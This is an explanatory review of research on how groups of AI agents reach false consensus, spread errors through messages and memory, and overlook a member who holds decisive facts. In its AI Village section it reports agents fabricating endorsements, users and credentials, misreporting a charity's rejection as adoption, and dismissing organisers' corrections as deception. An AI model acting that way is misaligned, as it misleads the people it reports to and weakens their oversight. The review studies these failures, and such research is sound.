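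The proof shows only that the two tasks are equally hard, so it sets no numerical limit. The ceiling of 0.64 to 0.89 comes from the signals and models Hu tested, and better ways of reading a model's activations could raise it. The proof also doesn't apply to a filter with new information, such as the result of running the code, because that filter no longer depends on what the agent already knows.

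### The tipping point

When agents revise one another's answers, this weakness affects the whole group. Hu's appendix gives a simple model of when a large group will settle on the wrong answer. Suppose that a share p of the agents start out right. Let μ be the share of the wrong agents who hold the most popular wrong answer, and let r be the average confidence of the wrong agents divided by that of the right ones. If every agent adopts the answer with the most confidence-weighted support, the right answer wins when

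p > μr(1 − p)

The two sides are equal at the tipping point:

p* = μr / (1 + μr)

Hu measured μ at about 0.61 and r at about 0.95, which gives a tipping point of about 37%. Tipping points for the four models tested ranged from 36% to 39%. As in a plain vote, a minority with the right answer can win if the wrong agents split their support. If the wrong agents were as confident as the right ones, the tipping point would be 50% if they all chose the same answer and 25% if they spread evenly over three. Correlated errors therefore raise the share of agents that must start out right.

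Groups of real models behaved roughly as predicted. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. The switch happened near the predicted point, although Hu's model had not been fitted to these runs. Hu still treats the model as an illustration. The model includes confidence, but hiding the agents' confidence scores from one another did not change the outcome.

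A plain vote would also have failed on most of these questions, since most of the agents began with the wrong answer. The experiment's contribution is to show that three rounds of revision didn't rescue them, and that several obvious remedies failed too:

- **More agents:** increasing the group from 6 to 24 made no difference.
- **Mixed models:** groups of three different models scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA, while their best member scored 71% to 77%.
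- **A correct minority:** the majority outvoted it in 71% to 100% of cases, although each run had only about 5 to 21 such cases.

The result for mixed models shows only that a mixed group did worse than its best member. Chen's three-model votes also did worse than their best member, without any discussion, so the result doesn't show that a mixed group falls into false consensus as easily as a uniform one.

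Hu also simulated how good a filter would have to be to prevent the collapse. In groups where wrong agents outnumbered right ones by at least four to one, every run without a filter ended in a confident wrong consensus. A filter with an AUROC of 0.64 lowered that rate only to 98%, but one with 0.89 lowered it to 41%, and one with about 0.96 almost eliminated it. Hu concludes that filters within the measured range leave the problem largely intact. That conclusion is fair for most of the models tested, but the best of them would have prevented more than half of these failures.

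Changing what the agents saw before they revised did help. A unanimous wrong panel produced about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed panel, so showing agents real disagreement offers some protection. Hu also tried having agents commit in advance to what would change their minds, but the evidence for this is still preliminary.

### When the messages contain arguments

Hu's agents saw no arguments, only how many peers had chosen each answer and, in some runs, how confident those peers were. The experiment therefore measures the effect of social pressure alone. To test individual revisions, Hu chose peers who always disagreed with the model, so they were wrong whenever the model was right. This makes harmful revisions more common than they would be in ordinary use. Most of the models were small and open, and the group experiments used only multiple-choice questions.

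Arguments could help agents if a correct argument is easier to recognise than to find. Wynn and colleagues compared ten groups of agents before and after debate, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found that the results depended on the subject. Six of the ten groups improved on school mathematics problems and only three on a broad test of academic knowledge, while every group got worse on common-sense questions. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent can check each step of a calculation but has little to check in an argument about what most people would expect.

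Even so, harmful revisions outnumbered beneficial ones overall. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. *SLMJury* (2026) found a similar weakness in copies of another small model, Qwen3-4B, which judged whether answers were correct. When the three judges disagreed at first, faulty reasoning from the others swayed the correct judge in 35% to 40% of cases.

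### Phase transitions and group size

Hu's tipping point concerns questions with a right answer, but groups can also agree strongly on something that none of their members strongly preferred. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026, presented at ICML) explains this with a model that physicists use for magnets. Agents in a debate tend to agree with one another, much as each atom in a magnet tends to line up with its neighbours. Randomness in the agents' answers disturbs their agreement, as heat disturbs the atoms' alignment.

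Suppose that there are two options, and let m be the share of agents choosing the first minus the share choosing the second. In its simplest form, the model updates m each round as follows:

m(next) = tanh(K × m + h)

K is the strength of conformity relative to randomness, and h is each agent's own bias. The function tanh is nearly a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. With no individual bias, a small imbalance shrinks if K is below 1 and grows if K is above 1. If 55% of the agents happen to choose the first option, m is 0.10. When K is 0.5, m falls to 0.05 in the next round and keeps shrinking. When K is 2, m rises to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 over five rounds, by which time 97% of the agents choose the first option.

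This change at K = 1 is a phase transition, an abrupt switch between two kinds of behaviour, in an infinitely large group, but it is more gradual in a group of ten. Okawa tested the prediction on tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between the symbols "O" and "I", or assigning jobs to people named Jane and John, while varying the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, and the strength of the agents' built-in bias. At low temperatures, but not at high ones, even a weak bias grew into near-unanimity within a few rounds. Letting each agent see fewer peers also weakened the consensus.

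The same thing happened on two tasks that were more realistic. Agents choosing investments converged on American shares, and agents judging responses from different models converged on favouring those from their own. At temperatures below about 0.5, the bias took hold within one or two rounds, and the agents also performed worse.

Okawa found that mixing models helped. On a scale from −1 to 1, groups of three identical agents ended with averages between −0.7 and 0.5, while mixed groups ended between −0.5 and 0.2. This is consistent with Hu's finding that mixed groups fail on hard questions, because models with different biases can weaken one another's pull towards an option without helping the group find a correct answer that few of them know. Raising the temperature doesn't always help. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it from 0.4 to 0.7, agents copied the majority slightly more often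 on mathematics problems and slightly less often on the college-level questions.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a naming game to study the effect of group size. Randomly paired agents each choose one of two words, gaining points if their words match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

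Groups sometimes strengthened a single agent's preference, but they could also create a preference where single agents had none, or reverse one. A single Llama agent, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", a group of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, a group of ten 72%, a group of 100 98%, and a group of 1,000 every time.

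A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group such luck averages out and the model's underlying tendency determines the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests ten agents may therefore see varied outcomes that disappear when the same system runs with thousands. But the game has no right answer and rewards agents for agreeing, so it doesn't measure how often larger groups agree on falsehoods.

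### Does debate add anything to voting?

A debate usually ends in a vote, so it can look successful even if the discussion contributed nothing. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by comparing debates among five agents with a vote on the same agents' first answers. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was as follows:

| Model | One agent | Two-round debate | Five-round debate | Vote without debate |
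|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

Voting gave the best average for both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. For Qwen, however, voting's advantage came entirely from the two mathematics benchmarks. On one of these, a test of simple arithmetic, voting scored 99% and a two-round debate scored 76%. On the other five benchmarks, the two-round debate did as well as voting or slightly better.

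Choi and colleagues explain the weak effect of debate with a mathematical argument. In their model, each agent holds a collection of tokens, one kind for each possible answer, and draws one at random to choose its answer. After all the agents answer, each adds one token for every answer given. Suppose five agents each start with six tokens for the right answer and four for a wrong one. On average, three agents will give the right answer and two the wrong one. Each agent then holds nine right tokens out of 15, which is still 60%. An individual debate may drift either way, but the expected share of right tokens stays the same. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

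Debate can make the final vote less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. In the earlier example, five independent voters are each right 70% of the time, and their majority is right 83.7% of the time. If they all copy one agent chosen at random, each is still right 70% of the time, but they now always give the same answer. The majority is therefore also right only 70% of the time, no better than a single agent.

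The main objection to the argument is that its agents only count answers and never judge whether an explanation is sound, even though judging explanations is the main reason for holding a debate. Choi and colleagues reply with data showing that the average accuracy of their real agents stayed nearly flat from round to round. This fits the theory, but average accuracy would also stay flat if beneficial and harmful revisions cancelled out.

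They also ran an unrealistic version in which any agent that gave a correct answer kept it from then on. For Qwen, this raised average accuracy to between 82% and 84%, well above voting. The program needed access to the right answers, so it was in effect the perfect filter that Hu's proof rules out for agents relying on their own signals. Two realistic versions instead pushed agents towards the majority's answer. Both were more accurate than ordinary debate but, on average, no more accurate than voting.

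Bertalanič and Fortuna used stricter controls. They compared debating agents both with ten agents that each revised their answers alone before voting and with agents that read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. On the mathematics problems, Qwen's debating agents scored 58.8%, those revising alone scored 61.0%, and those reading irrelevant reasoning scored 63.2%. On the college-level questions, debate scored 60.7% and revising alone scored 66.7%, yet the debating agents agreed with one another more (90.1% versus 81.7%). Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. All three models were small, and the agents saw only shortened versions of one another's explanations, so better models with full explanations might gain more from debate.

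*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports a much larger gap, but its evidence is weaker. Five models each drafted an answer to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o chose the best draft, while three other methods used ranking, scoring or a staged debate to choose one. The baseline won 82.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the debate. But GPT-4o also judged which method had won, so it was often assessing its own choice. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with it on only 68.4% of the comparisons. The researchers had written reference answers, but their main measure was the judge's preference, so the gap doesn't show how much more accurate the baseline was.

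### Diversity and trained confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that ordinary debate adds little, but argue that it lacks two things that help human groups. One is variety in the opening answers. They had the model produce ten answers and chose five for the debate, favouring distinct ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates with a correct opening answer from 79% to 91%.

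Choosing answers for variety lowers the share of right ones on easy questions. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, choosing five for variety keeps three right answers and both wrong ones, so the share falls from 80% to 60%. This may be why the method, used alone, scored about two percentage points below voting on the full academic-knowledge test for both models tested.

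The other thing missing from these discussions is confidence that tracks correctness. Zhu and colleagues trained agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, rewarding them when high confidence went with right answers. They also trained the agents to use one another's scores when revising. In Choi and colleagues' token model, a confident answer now adds more tokens than a hesitant one. If right answers come with more confidence on average, the expected share of tokens for the right answer rises each round, so the process is no longer a martingale.

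With both changes, debate beat voting for both models on all eight test sets reported, by an average of about 2.5 percentage points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the vote used five answers from an untrained model, while the debate used ten opening answers, several rounds of revision and extra training. A vote using the same amount of computation might have closed some of the gap. Both models were small, with 7 billion and 8 billion weights.

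These results fit with Hu's. Confidence scores that are only somewhat informative can't reliably identify each harmful revision, but they can still shift the average in the right direction. Without special training, Hu's wrong agents were about 95% as confident as the right ones, so the scores gave the group almost no help in telling which agents were right. Training can widen that difference, but the gain depends on right agents being more confident than wrong ones. That is least likely on questions that invite a shared misconception, and Zhu and colleagues don't report results for such questions separately.

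## How does one agent's error spread through messages and memory?

Agents in a debate all work on the same question, so each has a chance to notice another's mistake. In longer projects, agents divide the work and build on one another's results. An agent that receives a wrong result may have no reason to look into the question behind it, and the mistake then becomes a premise for later work.

### How a guess becomes a premise

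Typically, one agent makes a guess and notes some doubt about it. A summary includes the guess but leaves out the doubt, and the next agent to read it treats the guess as established. A wrong guess can spread this way without conformity, because the later agents see nothing to disagree with.

Doubt can also disappear without a summary, if the message has no place for it. Suppose an agent is 60% sure which of two customers named Lee placed an order. The next agent needs a single customer number to look up the order, so the first agent passes on its best guess, with nothing to show that it was unsure. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) introduces the term "confidence laundering" for such handovers, which lead later agents to trust an uncertain decision too much.

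The effect grows with the number of steps. If a result depends on five independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9^5, or 59%. An agent that assumes the first four steps are right would still report 90% confidence in the result.

Attaching a confidence score to every message would only partly solve the problem. As *LProp* (2026) points out, a score doesn't include the alternatives. A score of 60% would give the second agent reason to be careful, but it wouldn't show that there is another customer named Lee. The scores may also be poor. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that confidence estimates drawn from an agent's own responses didn't consistently outperform a simple baseline.

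### The AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which models from several companies pursue open-ended goals together, such as reducing global poverty or creating a popular daily puzzle. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, started it in April 2025 with four agents running two hours a day. It had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day by the time Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and the agents talk in a group chat.

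The agents depend heavily on summaries. According to the AI Village FAQ, the system prompts each agent after every 40 actions to write down what to remember. The agent adds this note to its memory file and starts a new session, in which it sees the file and the latest events but not most of its earlier work. When the file gets too long, the agent rewrites it to be shorter, so an old fact may pass through many rewrites.

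Kozobarich found that agents often catch a false belief within a session, because they can compare it with the log of their actions. After several summaries, only the conclusion is left. A note that a problem is solved, or that the agent checked a document thoroughly, then looks reliable even if the original check was incomplete. The agents can search the Village's history for their old records, but they rarely do. *HaluMem*, a benchmark for the memory systems of AI agents, found related faults in other systems, including invented, conflicting and missing entries.

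OpenAI's o3, for example, made up a placeholder name and password when it got stuck setting up a Twitter account. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that o3 often invented such data and later forgot it was fake, far more than the other models did.

In a larger incident, a mistake spread between agents. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and several Claude agents promoted it by email to charities. Only Heifer International replied, sending separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal meant the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had declined it but also "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, the agents turned this into claims that Heifer had adopted the tool and was deploying it globally. In one version, Heifer's teams were using it to check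 the eligibility of over 100 million people.

Lost information can't fully explain this. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of validation, and the agent kept repeating the claim. The agents also exaggerated when nobody had supplied a false claim to start from. When they promoted their puzzle game a little later, most of them began inventing users and endorsements within about five to ten emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent only seven emails, kept to the truth. The agents' readiness to embellish probably mattered as much as the spread of the original error.

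Corrections from people didn't always help. Kozobarich describes how the agents hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When the organisers said it didn't exist, the agents concluded that the organisers were deceiving them. The agents took the logs of their own search as evidence that the document was real. In another case, the agents voted an agent called Claude Code out of a game after a technical failure. An organiser confirmed that the failure was real, but one agent still recorded in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed technical problems.

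Even an accurate note may have no effect. In May 2026, the organisers asked the agents to improve their memories. According to an AI-written summary on the page for AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had sent the same feedback twice despite a note telling it to check for duplicates, and concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". Several agents responded by turning their notes into scripts, such as one that blocks a message until the agent fills in a short form.

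These cases show how errors can spread through messages and memory, but not how often they do, because the Village is not a controlled experiment and both writers chose striking incidents. The Heifer emails also date from 2025, and newer models may embellish less.

### A model of how errors spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard model of contagion to describe how a single false claim spreads through a group of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if it states or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it with probability b, the transmission rate, to each agent that reads its messages. It drops the claim with probability d, the recovery rate, which covers forgetting, self-correction and outside checks.

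If s_i is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim, its probability in the next round is

s_i(next) = (1 − d) × s_i + (1 − s_i) × f_i

Here f_i is the chance that at least one incoming message leads agent i to adopt the claim:

f_i = 1 − the product of (1 − b × s_j) over every agent j that i reads

For example, suppose an agent reads messages from two others that have both adopted the claim, and b is 0.37. Each message fails with probability 0.63, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.63², or about 60%.

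Whether the claim spreads widely depends on the two rates and on who reads whom. The model summarises who reads whom with a number called the spectral radius. Suppose every agent starts with a score of 1, and in each round its new score is the sum of the previous scores of the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the total score grows per round over the long run. In a group of six where everyone reads everyone else, each agent adds up five scores, so every score goes from 1 to 5 to 25, and the spectral radius is 5.

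While few agents have adopted the claim, their expected number grows each round by a factor of about

1 − d + b × (spectral radius)

The claim therefore spreads at first if b × (spectral radius) > d.

For fully connected groups of five, Xie and colleagues estimated b at 0.37 and d at 0.025, which gives a growth factor of about 2.5 per round. Extrapolated to six agents, the factor is 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 5, or about 2.8. If one of the six starts with the claim, the full equation gives an expected 2.8 agents holding it after one round, 4.8 after two and 5.7 after three. Growth slows only because few agents are left to adopt the claim.

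At this transmission rate, no amount of forgetting or self-correction could stop the initial growth. Even if all six agents dropped the claim after every round (d = 1), each adopter would already have passed it to 1.85 others on average. If agents dropped the claim half the time, b would have to fall below 0.1 to prevent growth. Making agents slower to accept a claim can therefore prevent growth in cases where quicker recovery alone can't.

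### Where the condition fails

In an assembly line of agents, each agent reads only the one before it. The first agent reads nobody, so its score in the scoring exercise falls to zero after one round. The second agent's score falls to zero after two rounds, and so on, until every score is zero. A one-way chain of any length therefore has a spectral radius of zero and never meets the condition for growth.

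Yet an error can easily travel the length of a chain. For a chain of five agents, Xie and colleagues estimated b at 0.92, so a claim has a 72% chance (0.92^4) of crossing all four links in four rounds. The spectral radius does not capture this because it measures growth that continues indefinitely, which requires loops that return a claim to earlier agents. The model does predict that a claim in a chain will eventually die out, but with the fitted d of 0.005, the first agent would still have a 50% chance of holding it after 138 rounds, and the experiment ran for only five rounds.

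Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four arrangements of five agents, two of them layered, but don't discuss this gap. The results were as follows, with the spectral radius calculated here from the layout of each group:

| Arrangement | Spectral radius | b | d | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with random back-links | 0 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
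| Central agent with four others | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The spectral radius is a poor guide to how many agents the error reached in these short runs. The error reached more agents in the plain chain, which has the lowest spectral radius, than in the chain with back-links. The fully connected group has the highest value but ranked second in agents reached. For a chain, a developer would learn more from b and the number of links.

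The fitted value of b fell from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the fully connected group, even though Xie and colleagues interpret b as the agents' susceptibility, separate from the group's layout. A value of b measured in one arrangement therefore can't safely predict what will happen in another. Perhaps agents that read many messages pay less attention to each one. The good fit of the curves is also weak evidence for the model, since the researchers adjusted two numbers to match four points on each curve.

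The "error" in this experiment was a random, meaningless codeword, which was easy to detect but gave the agents nothing to doubt or check. The fitted rates therefore describe how readily agents copy text, and may be very different for a claim that an agent could recognise as false.

### An outdated notice in real workflows

In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues used six popular software frameworks for building groups of agents. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and tracked how many agents relied on it. Every agent did in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth. Some groups included an agent assigned to review the work, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

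Ordinary mistakes are probably less dangerous than these rates suggest, because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which models learn to treat as authoritative. A doubtful remark from another agent might not spread as far.

In groups with a lead agent, how far the notice spread depended heavily on where it started. When it started with the lead agent, it reached the whole group in both frameworks tested. When it started with a worker, it reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Workers in these groups communicate mainly through the lead agent, so a worker's error spreads only if the lead agent passes it on. Central control can therefore limit the spread of workers' mistakes while leaving the group exposed to the lead agent's.

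Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as other work builds on them. This is plausible, because a late correction conflicts with every document that relies on the error, but their data don't test it directly. They counted the contaminated rounds before a correction, which rose from 1.0 when the correction came at step two to 3.9 when it came at step six. This count would be higher for later corrections even if they worked perfectly. It does show how much work someone would have to recheck, which is easier with a record of which claims depend on which.

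### Error amplification by architecture

The most widely quoted figures on how groups magnify errors come from Kim and colleagues. The first version of their paper, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations and reported that separate agents whose outputs are pooled amplify errors 17.2 times, while groups under a lead agent amplify them only 4.4 times. It is tempting to conclude that a group without a lead agent makes 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent, but the paper's own success rates rule that out:

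| Arrangement | Average success rate | Reported error amplification | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Separate agents, outputs pooled | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Lead agent | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Lead agent plus peer messages | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The last column follows from the success rates. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a group that failed every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures. The first version nevertheless defined amplification as the ratio of failure rates. The later version, which covers 260 configurations, attributes the large figures to an analysis of the text that agents produced while working, and defines a separate measure for failed tasks. In that version, amplification had no statistically significant effect on performance once the analysis accounted for other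 features of the groups, such as their efficiency.

We can also learn little from the figure of 17.2 about how errors spread between agents, because the separate agents never exchanged messages. Kim and colleagues attribute the figure to the lack of any check before the program pooled the agents' outputs.

Passing work between agents can remove some kinds of error while letting others build up. Single agents left out necessary facts or constraints in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% under a lead agent. Contradictions were also less common under a lead agent, at 9.1% compared with 12.3% to 18.7% for single agents. But in hybrid groups, where agents also messaged one another directly, accumulated rounding and unit errors rose to 26.4%, compared with 20.9% to 24.1% for single agents.

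All four kinds of group did better than a single agent on financial analysis and worse on planning, but on web research the result depended on how the group was organized. Debate improved performance by 9.2%, having a lead agent made almost no difference, and separate agents did 35% worse. Across the original 180 configurations, using a group lowered performance by 3.5% on average, with wide variation.

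### Tracing errors in research reports

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors spread by working backwards from the output of three open-source "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In these systems, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents combine the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. One system, MS-Agent, also has a reporter agent that drafts the chapters.

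The researchers looked for sentences in the final report that their cited sources didn't support. For each one, they checked whether the agent that wrote it had been faithful to its inputs and carried over the right citations. If not, they attributed the error to that agent. Otherwise, they repeated the check on the agent that had supplied the information. They used another model to make these judgements, which matched those of human annotators for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

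The orchestrator introduced most of the errors in all three systems' reports, with 84.7% in Nvidia's AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent, and 100% in TrajectoryKit. In MS-Agent, the reporter introduced the rest. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q were faulty or missing citations, and the others were hallucinations, or claims that its inputs didn't support. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attached to a real source.

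Some errors did pass through several agents unchanged. In one case, a searcher made up a claim that the researcher and the orchestrator both repeated. The percentages probably undercount such errors, because the tracing stops at the first faulty agent it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled from its notes, more than twice the orchestrator's rate, but the tracing attributed only 14.8% of the errors in the reports to it. This is partly because many of its notes never reached the final report.

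Agents made far fewer mistakes when they condensed one document than when they combined several. Searchers in AI-Q made mistakes in 3.8% of the excerpts they copied from single pages, but in 62% of the sentences they wrote summarising all the results of a search. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator the excerpts instead of the researchers' notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information produced a similar gain on the first measure and a smaller one on the second. With only 50 reports per version, the gains could partly be due to chance. The overall quality of the reports hardly changed.

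## Why do groups of agents overrule a member who is right?

A group of agents can have all the facts it needs and still choose the wrong answer. If only one or two members have the decisive evidence, the others may never hear it or may give it too little weight.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced for human groups in 1985. In this task, the facts that every member knows favour a wrong choice, while facts that only one member knows reveal the right one.

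Suppose that four agents must hire either Avery or Blake, and that every strength counts equally. All four know the same three strengths of Avery's and the same one of Blake's. Each also knows one more strength of Blake's that no other agent knows. Each agent therefore counts three strengths for Avery and two for Blake, so if they vote before sharing what they know, all four choose Avery. But together they know five strengths of Blake's and only three of Avery's, so Blake is the better candidate.

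Discussion helps only if enough agents mention what they alone know. If only one does, the other three count as many strengths for Blake as for Avery, but the speaker has learned nothing new and still prefers Avery. Three of the four must share their facts for every agent to count more strengths for Blake than for Avery. If the agents talk about Avery's strengths instead, they hear only what they already knew and may take their agreement as confirmation that Avery is better.

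Anthropic gave tasks like this to groups of four Claude agents, which chose between two options in hiring, investment or property decisions. Each model played 400 episodes, and a group succeeded if a majority voted for the right option. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of episodes, while groups of the other models succeeded in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the decisions were easy.

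*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a larger set of 65 tasks. In one task, agents choose an evacuation route. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents must combine these two facts to rule out the bridge. Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

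People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, human participants were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. For GPT-4.1 agents, the figures were 23.3% and 73.3%.

It is unclear how much improving the models will help. In Anthropic's test, performance rose with the models' general capability, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Their best groups, made up of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents, reached 67.1%.

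### Do the informed members speak up?

A group can miss a decisive fact because nobody mentions it or because nobody acts on it. To find out which, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6%, and that of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%. Gemini-2.5-Flash groups averaged 55% on the full benchmark, so the starting figures look too low and the true gain may be smaller. But 98.2% is still far above 55%, which suggests that agents can use the facts well if they see them before a consensus forms.

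Telling agents to share everything was less effective than forcing them to. GPT-4.1 groups given that instruction scored only 46.7% on three tasks. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven. These gains were measured on just seven tasks for the smaller groups and five for the larger.

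Even an agent that voices its disagreement may later give in. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguished agents that hid their disagreement from agents that changed their answer privately too. They asked each agent for two answers in every round, one for the group and one kept private. An agent withholds its dissent if it privately disagreed with the majority but publicly states the majority's answer. It internalises that answer if its private answer changes to match.

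Their mathematical model describes a large group in which almost everyone starts out wrong. An agent with the right answer withholds it with probability c, and an agent that withholds then internalises the majority's answer with probability a. If the agent speaks up instead, its listeners may reconsider, and so may the agent itself. Let γ be the average net gain in right agents each time one of them speaks up. The number of right agents then changes each round by a factor of

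1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The right answer spreads if this factor is above 1, which requires c to be below the critical rate

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the critical rate is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. If a rises to 0.9, the critical rate falls to 40%. A group whose correct members stay silent half the time would therefore recover when a is 0.5 but not when a is 0.9.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models. On three of the four sets of tasks, the further a group's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less discussion helped. Telling agents to value cohesion made them withhold more, and telling them to answer honestly made them withhold less. But forcing agents to state their private answers often wasn't enough to make discussion more useful. Of the four models tested this way, only GPT-4o-mini gained noticeably more from discussion.

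Models that reason at length before answering withheld less than the others but internalised more. They also shared mostly evidence for their own answers. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes the same bias in human groups, which also tend to discuss facts members already have in common more often than private ones. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared the decisive facts more often and gained more from discussion. The other models also gained more when their reasoning was switched off.

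These agents could post only an answer and at most one clue per round, with no arguments, so the results may not carry over to open discussion. An agent's private answer is also a model output, and it may not reflect a firmer belief than its public answer. The mathematical model underestimated how often groups recovered because it leaves out the new facts that agents learn from one another.

### Drawing out the missing facts

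Developers can change the discussion so that it depends less on agents volunteering what they know. Li and colleagues tested a routine in which each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Groups of three different models scored between 73% and 80% on the same 18 tasks.

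Telling one agent to argue against the others was less dependable. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% on three tasks, but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. A group that already shares its facts well may be hurt more than helped by a member told to object.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate program to decide which agent speaks next and what to ask it. The program either asks the agent that disagrees most with the group to explain why, or asks the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned. The program isn't given the answer or told which facts are missing. Across 12 models, its best version averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents took turns. Removing the requests to quiet agents reduced accuracy the most.

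The comparison has weaknesses. The program's scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that Babu and colleagues tested it on only some of the benchmark's 65 tasks, while the 26% comes from earlier results. The program also tries several possible next messages before choosing one, which takes extra computation. But the 57-point gap is too large for these differences to explain easily.

### Scepticism and openness

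A group that listens to a lone dissenter risks following someone who is wrong or dishonest. Anthropic measured this risk in a companion test. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered, and nobody warned the listener. The listener could still discover the liar, because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

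As the scout lied more often, the Claude Sonnet models' accuracy on the route decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to an ideal listener, which ignores a scout as soon as contradictions with two others show that it is lying.

Ignoring any claim that only one source makes would be a crude way to protect the listener from the liar, and in the hiring example it would discard all four facts that make Blake the better candidate. Accepting every such claim would get Blake hired but leave the listener open to lies. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents uniformly more or less sceptical fixes one failure but worsens the other. Scepticism can also keep the informed agent from speaking, if it doubts its own fact because the rest of the group seems to have settled on another answer.

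An agent could tell the two situations apart, because other scouts contradict the liar, while the other agents in Blake's case just don't know about his hidden strengths. An agent that distinguishes contradicted claims from unconfirmed ones can do well in both tests. Human institutions make similar distinctions. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from people with a stake in the case but protect a lone witness.

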